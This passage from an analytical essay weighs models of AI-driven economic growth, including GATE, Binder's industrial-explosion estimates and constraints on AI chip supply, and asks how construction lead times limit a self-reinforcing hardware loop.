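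By this model, developers still have plenty of room to scale up training runs, since even the largest known run used only a tiny share of the world's computing power. Effective compute has also grown much faster than Davidson expected. At its recent rate of about 31-fold a year, a 10,000-fold increase would take less than three years, even without acceleration. But nobody has measured how much compute full automation requires, and the model leaves out data shortages and the time companies need to deploy AI.

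### GATE and the price of building quickly

*GATE* simulates the whole world economy. An imaginary planner who knows the future divides output between consumption, chips, research and other capital so as to give people the most valuable consumption over time. Research improves hardware and software according to equations of the same form:

growth rate of efficiency = θ × efficiency^(−φ) × (research spending)^λ

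With φ above zero, each improvement makes the next one harder to find. Growth also slows as efficiency approaches a physical limit.

The planner uses compute to train models, which raises the share of tasks AI can do, and to run them, which raises the number of AI workers on each task. The share of automated tasks rises with the logarithm of compute. If full automation takes 10,000 times as much compute as the level at which automation starts to spread, each tenfold increase automates another quarter of the tasks people still did at the start. Running a model for longer can partly replace training. In one of the paper's examples, 100 times as much computation per task has the same effect as a tenfold larger training run.

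*GATE* has a formula for the extra cost of expanding quickly. Let x be the number of new chips bought per year as a fraction of the chips already installed. Rearranged to give the average cost of a new chip relative to its normal price, the formula is

relative cost = [(1 + a × x)^χ − 1] ÷ (χ × a × x)

For illustration, if a is 1 and χ is 3, buying half as many chips as are already installed costs 1.6 times the normal price per chip, and buying twice as many as are installed costs 4.3 times the normal price. The paper considers values of χ above 2.

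The planner can therefore get chips as quickly as it wants if it pays enough. The paper cites the time needed to build chip factories as a reason for a high χ, but models that time as a cost. A real company couldn't get a factory built by next month even if it offered ten times the usual price.

In *AI and explosive growth redux*, Potlogea and Ho (2025) report that with their model's default settings, world economic growth can exceed 20 percent a year when AI has automated only 30 percent of tasks. Growth above 30 percent, which economists in this debate call explosive, requires automating about 50 to 70 percent of tasks. Tasks in the model are complements, with an elasticity of substitution of about 0.6, so these results do not depend on an elasticity above one.

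The planner would have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, almost a quarter of world output and more than 100 times that year's sales of AI chips. Potlogea and Ho considered several explanations for the gap between this figure and actual investment but could not identify the main one. Limited supply probably explains much of the gap, because factories could not have produced that many chips in one year at any price.

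They also tested more conservative assumptions. In one version, developers capture only part of the benefit of their research, investors doubt that AI can automate most tasks, and workers who lose their jobs to AI do not find new ones. Growth still reaches 12 percent a year when AI has automated 40 percent of tasks. With only the assumptions about research and investors, initial AI investment falls from 24 to 15 percent of world output. None of these changes makes factories slower to build, so the results do not test the assumption about hardware.

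Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), which announced the model, warned that the model lets AI replace physical labor without robots. The authors do not treat the results as forecasts, and Potlogea and Ho called the default prediction of 23 percent growth in 2027 far too aggressive. The simulation shows that complementary tasks alone do not rule out very fast growth, but it is much weaker evidence of how soon such growth could begin.

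### An industrial explosion

*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) makes the strongest case that physical production can also grow quickly. Binder, a researcher at the foundation Coefficient Giving, assumes that AI can do all human cognitive work, and can therefore control robots, and that there are no other new technologies.

He uses input-output tables, in which statisticians record what each industry buys from every other. The economist Wassily Leontief developed them in the 1930s, and the mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find the maximum growth rate of an economy that produces all its own inputs. At that rate, every industry's output exactly covers three uses:

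output = materials used up + replacement of worn-out capital + growth rate × capital

Suppose an economy has $100 of machines, including robots, and makes $130 of goods a year. It uses $40 of the goods as materials and $10 to replace worn-out machines. If it turns the remaining $80 into new machines, it grows 80 percent a year and doubles in roughly a year. If people consume half of the $80, doubling takes about twice as long. Today's economy can't grow like this because there would be nobody to operate the extra machines.

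Binder applied the method to 2017 data for 402 American industries. An economy with robots in place of workers could double its physical output about once a year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction time. If it reinvested half its output, it would double every 20 months. Without fossil fuels, the doubling time would be closer to two years than one. A tenfold increase in the cost of robots and chips would hardly change the doubling time, because they make up a small part of total output.

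These rates describe an economy that already has robots throughout its industries. Binder also simulated the transition to such an economy, using a simpler table of 71 sectors, and found that overall production would take several years to double. Electricity generation would double in about four years and again in the next two. Prices of physical goods would rise at first as investors competed for machinery and construction workers, and factories might employ more people for a while.

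He has a good answer to the objection that people will still have to do some tasks. Even if they have to do one task in 20, production can grow 20-fold, and he expects engineers to have automated the last tasks by then. His answer to the objection about scarce materials is also fairly strong, since mining makes up only about 1 percent of output. Oil would run short, but other sources of energy could replace it.

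The tables are much weaker evidence about specialized equipment. They record a machine's price but not how many companies can make it or how long those companies take to expand. A tenfold price increase may hardly affect the growth rate in Binder's calculation, but a five-year wait for one essential machine could delay everything that depends on it.

Researchers at Forethought, a research institute in Oxford, expect growth to become even faster. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill describe three phases in which AI first directs human workers, then runs machines that can build copies of themselves, and finally manufactures products atom by atom. They discuss the case for output doubling every week and the limits from natural resources. They also argue that a self-sustaining loop is more likely in physical industry than in software.

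That last argument is plausible because a second factory roughly doubles output without any new ideas, whereas algorithms improve only when researchers find something new. But doubling every week would require technologies that do not exist. Binder's yearly doubling requires only robots that can do human work, so it is the better case to compare with current supply.

### What limits the supply of AI chips

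The world's computing power for AI has grown about threefold a year. One estimate splits this growth into three factors:

1.4 × 1.2 × 1.8 = 3.0

| Source of growth | Factor per year | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Better chips | 1.4 | Progress in chip technology |
| New factories | 1.2 | Supply of lithography machines until at least 2030 |
| Wafers diverted to AI from other devices | 1.8 | AI's share can't exceed 100 percent |

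Wafers are the silicon discs on which factories make chips. AI's share of the wafers made with N3, one of the most advanced processes, is expected to rise from 60 to 86 percent by the end of 2027. Because a share can't exceed 100 percent, a 60 percent share can grow at most 1.67-fold, which is less than one more year of growth at the current rate, and an 86 percent share at most 1.16-fold. Newer processes will add wafers, but AI can't keep taking a larger share of those for long either.

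Without diversion, computing power would grow by a factor of 1.4 × 1.2, or about 1.7, a year. Over five years that is a 13-fold increase, compared with about 250-fold at the present rate. Growth slows similarly in Davidson's model once developers can no longer raise the share of AI chips used in the largest training run. Better software would still make effective compute grow faster than computing power, as it would if spending stopped growing.

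Growth in computing capacity has already slowed somewhat. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, found that total capacity had grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, but in the latest year it grew 2.6-fold. The latest rate is close to the growth in quarterly chip sales since 2024. This is expected, because when sales grow at a steady rate for several years, most of the chips in use are recent, and total capacity comes to grow at the same rate as sales.

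Supply forecasts can also be too low. In 2025 AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projected that compute would grow 2.25-fold a year, with chips becoming 1.35 times as efficient and production rising 1.65-fold. Actual growth has been faster. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* recommends extrapolating recent trends after investigating their causes. For wafers, those causes are a reason against simple extrapolation, because much of the growth comes from a source that must soon run out.

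New factories contribute only a factor of 1.2 because they need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on advanced chips. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, sells them. To make more, ASML needs more precision parts from its suppliers, which may have to build factories first. When AI chip prices rise, the supply of these machines therefore takes years to increase.

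AI chips also need stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and a shortage of HBM can hold back shipments even when there are enough processors.

As with wafers, AI can use more electricity for a while by taking a larger share of the supply. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI expects its data center capacity to rise from 1.9 gigawatts in 2025 to at least 10 in 2027. For OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026, a 2.5- to 3-fold increase in power should increase computing about fourfold, so each watt would support 1.3 to 1.6 times as much computing as the year before. AI 2027 projected that AI would use 60 gigawatts worldwide by the end of 2027, including 50 in the United States, or about 3.5 percent of the country's generating capacity. If AI's power use then kept growing 2.5-fold a year, it would equal that entire capacity in less than four years.

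After that, AI could grow only as fast as electricity supply and chip efficiency allowed. Even in Binder's simulation, electricity generation at first grows 19 percent a year, doubling in about four years. With the same gains in efficiency, computing would then grow 1.6- to 1.9-fold a year, about as fast as when AI can no longer take wafers from other devices.

Heat is a much more distant limit. *GATE* caps usable computing at 2 × 10^38 operations a year, based on the best efficiency that conventional chips could reach and 1 percent of the solar energy the Earth receives. That is roughly 400 million times what 15 million H100s can do in a year at peak speed. Starting from that many H100s, computing would take 18 years to reach the cap if it tripled every year.

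### How many AI agents the new chips could run

These limits still allow a very large number of AI workers. Li and Bye (2026) estimate in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* that the chips produced through 2027 could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents with today's most capable models. With cheaper models, the upper bound is nearly 2 billion, according to Stewart (2026) in the October 8 edition of *The Epoch Brief*.

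Li and Bye consider high-bandwidth memory the main bottleneck, so they started from projected memory shipments for 2025 to 2027 and calculated how many GB300 chips these could supply. A GB300 has about 288 gigabytes of this memory, so a million terabytes would be enough for about 3.5 million chips. They then multiplied the number of chips by the number of agents each can run.

An agent that runs all year works 8,760 hours, more than four times as many as a full-time employee. A hundred million agents would therefore work as many hours as about 440 million people. But hours are a poor measure of output, because agents still fail at many tasks that people can do. The estimate also describes how many agents the chips could run, not how many customers will want. Some chips will go to training and research, and others may sit unused until a data center is available.

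The estimate matters for the growth debate because it suggests cognitive labor could become abundant before robots do. If so, the next few years will show how much AI can speed up factory construction while people still do most of the physical work.

### What lead times do to the loop

A large data center of about one gigawatt takes around two years to build. Suppose that chips cost the same throughout, never wear out, and start working a fixed time after their owners pay for them. If r is yearly earnings per dollar of chips and owners reinvest everything, steady growth g satisfies

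g = r × e^(−g × delay)

The last term appears because the chips that start working today were paid for by an earlier, smaller stock of chips. The table gives the stock's doubling time.

| Delay | Chips earn back their cost in one year | Chips earn back their cost in five weeks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 months | 25 days |
| 1 year | 15 months | 5 months |
| 2 years | 20 months | 8 months |
| 5 years | 31 months | 15 months |

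A tenfold rise in earnings makes growth ten times as fast if there is no delay, but only about twice as fast if the delay is five years. Cutting the delay from five years to one also about doubles the speed of growth.

People who expect slow growth can still accept that AI will be extremely profitable. More money pays for overtime, larger building crews and several projects at once, but the supply chain still has to expand step by step. A maker of lithography machines needs more parts before it can supply a new chip factory, and the factory has to test its equipment before it can sell chips. If these delays add up to five years, growth will be gradual at first even with enormous profits. Scarce equipment also becomes more expensive, so each dollar of earnings buys fewer chips.

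Those who expect fast growth can reply that lead times only delay the expansion. Companies can start hundreds of factories at once, and in the table even a five-year delay allows the stock to double every 15 months if chips are profitable enough. High prices also encourage suppliers to expand and customers to find substitutes. Today's lead times partly reflect a shortage of skilled people, which AI engineers and robots could relieve by working around the clock.

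The reply is convincing about the long run, provided robots become as capable as Binder assumes. For the next few years, the supply evidence points to slower hardware growth, because AI will soon use most of the advanced wafers and robots do not yet build factories. The table's faster column also depends on chips staying that profitable as their number grows, which requires demand for AI work to grow too.

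Growth in computing power after 2027 will be an important test of the hardware loop. If it falls toward 1.7-fold a year as AI's share of wafers levels off, the loop is still weak. If it stays near threefold, factories must be expanding much faster than 20 percent a year, or chips must be improving faster than before. A year or two earlier, shipments of lithography machines should show which is happening, since a new factory needs them before it can produce anything.

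Construction times are a more direct test of whether AI labor relieves the bottleneck. If a hundred million agents are at work in 2028 and a chip factory still takes two years to build, a shortage of cognitive labor was probably not what slowed construction. Binder's scenario would also require tens of millions of robots within a few years and about 19 percent annual growth in electricity generation.

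High chip prices fit both views, because Binder also expects physical goods to become more expensive at the start of a boom. The views differ on how much production increases afterwards. If rents stay high for three or four years and factories add capacity no faster than before, supply responds weakly to price. If high rents lead to a surge of new factories and then fall while AI is still spreading, investment has removed the bottleneck and the loop can speed up.
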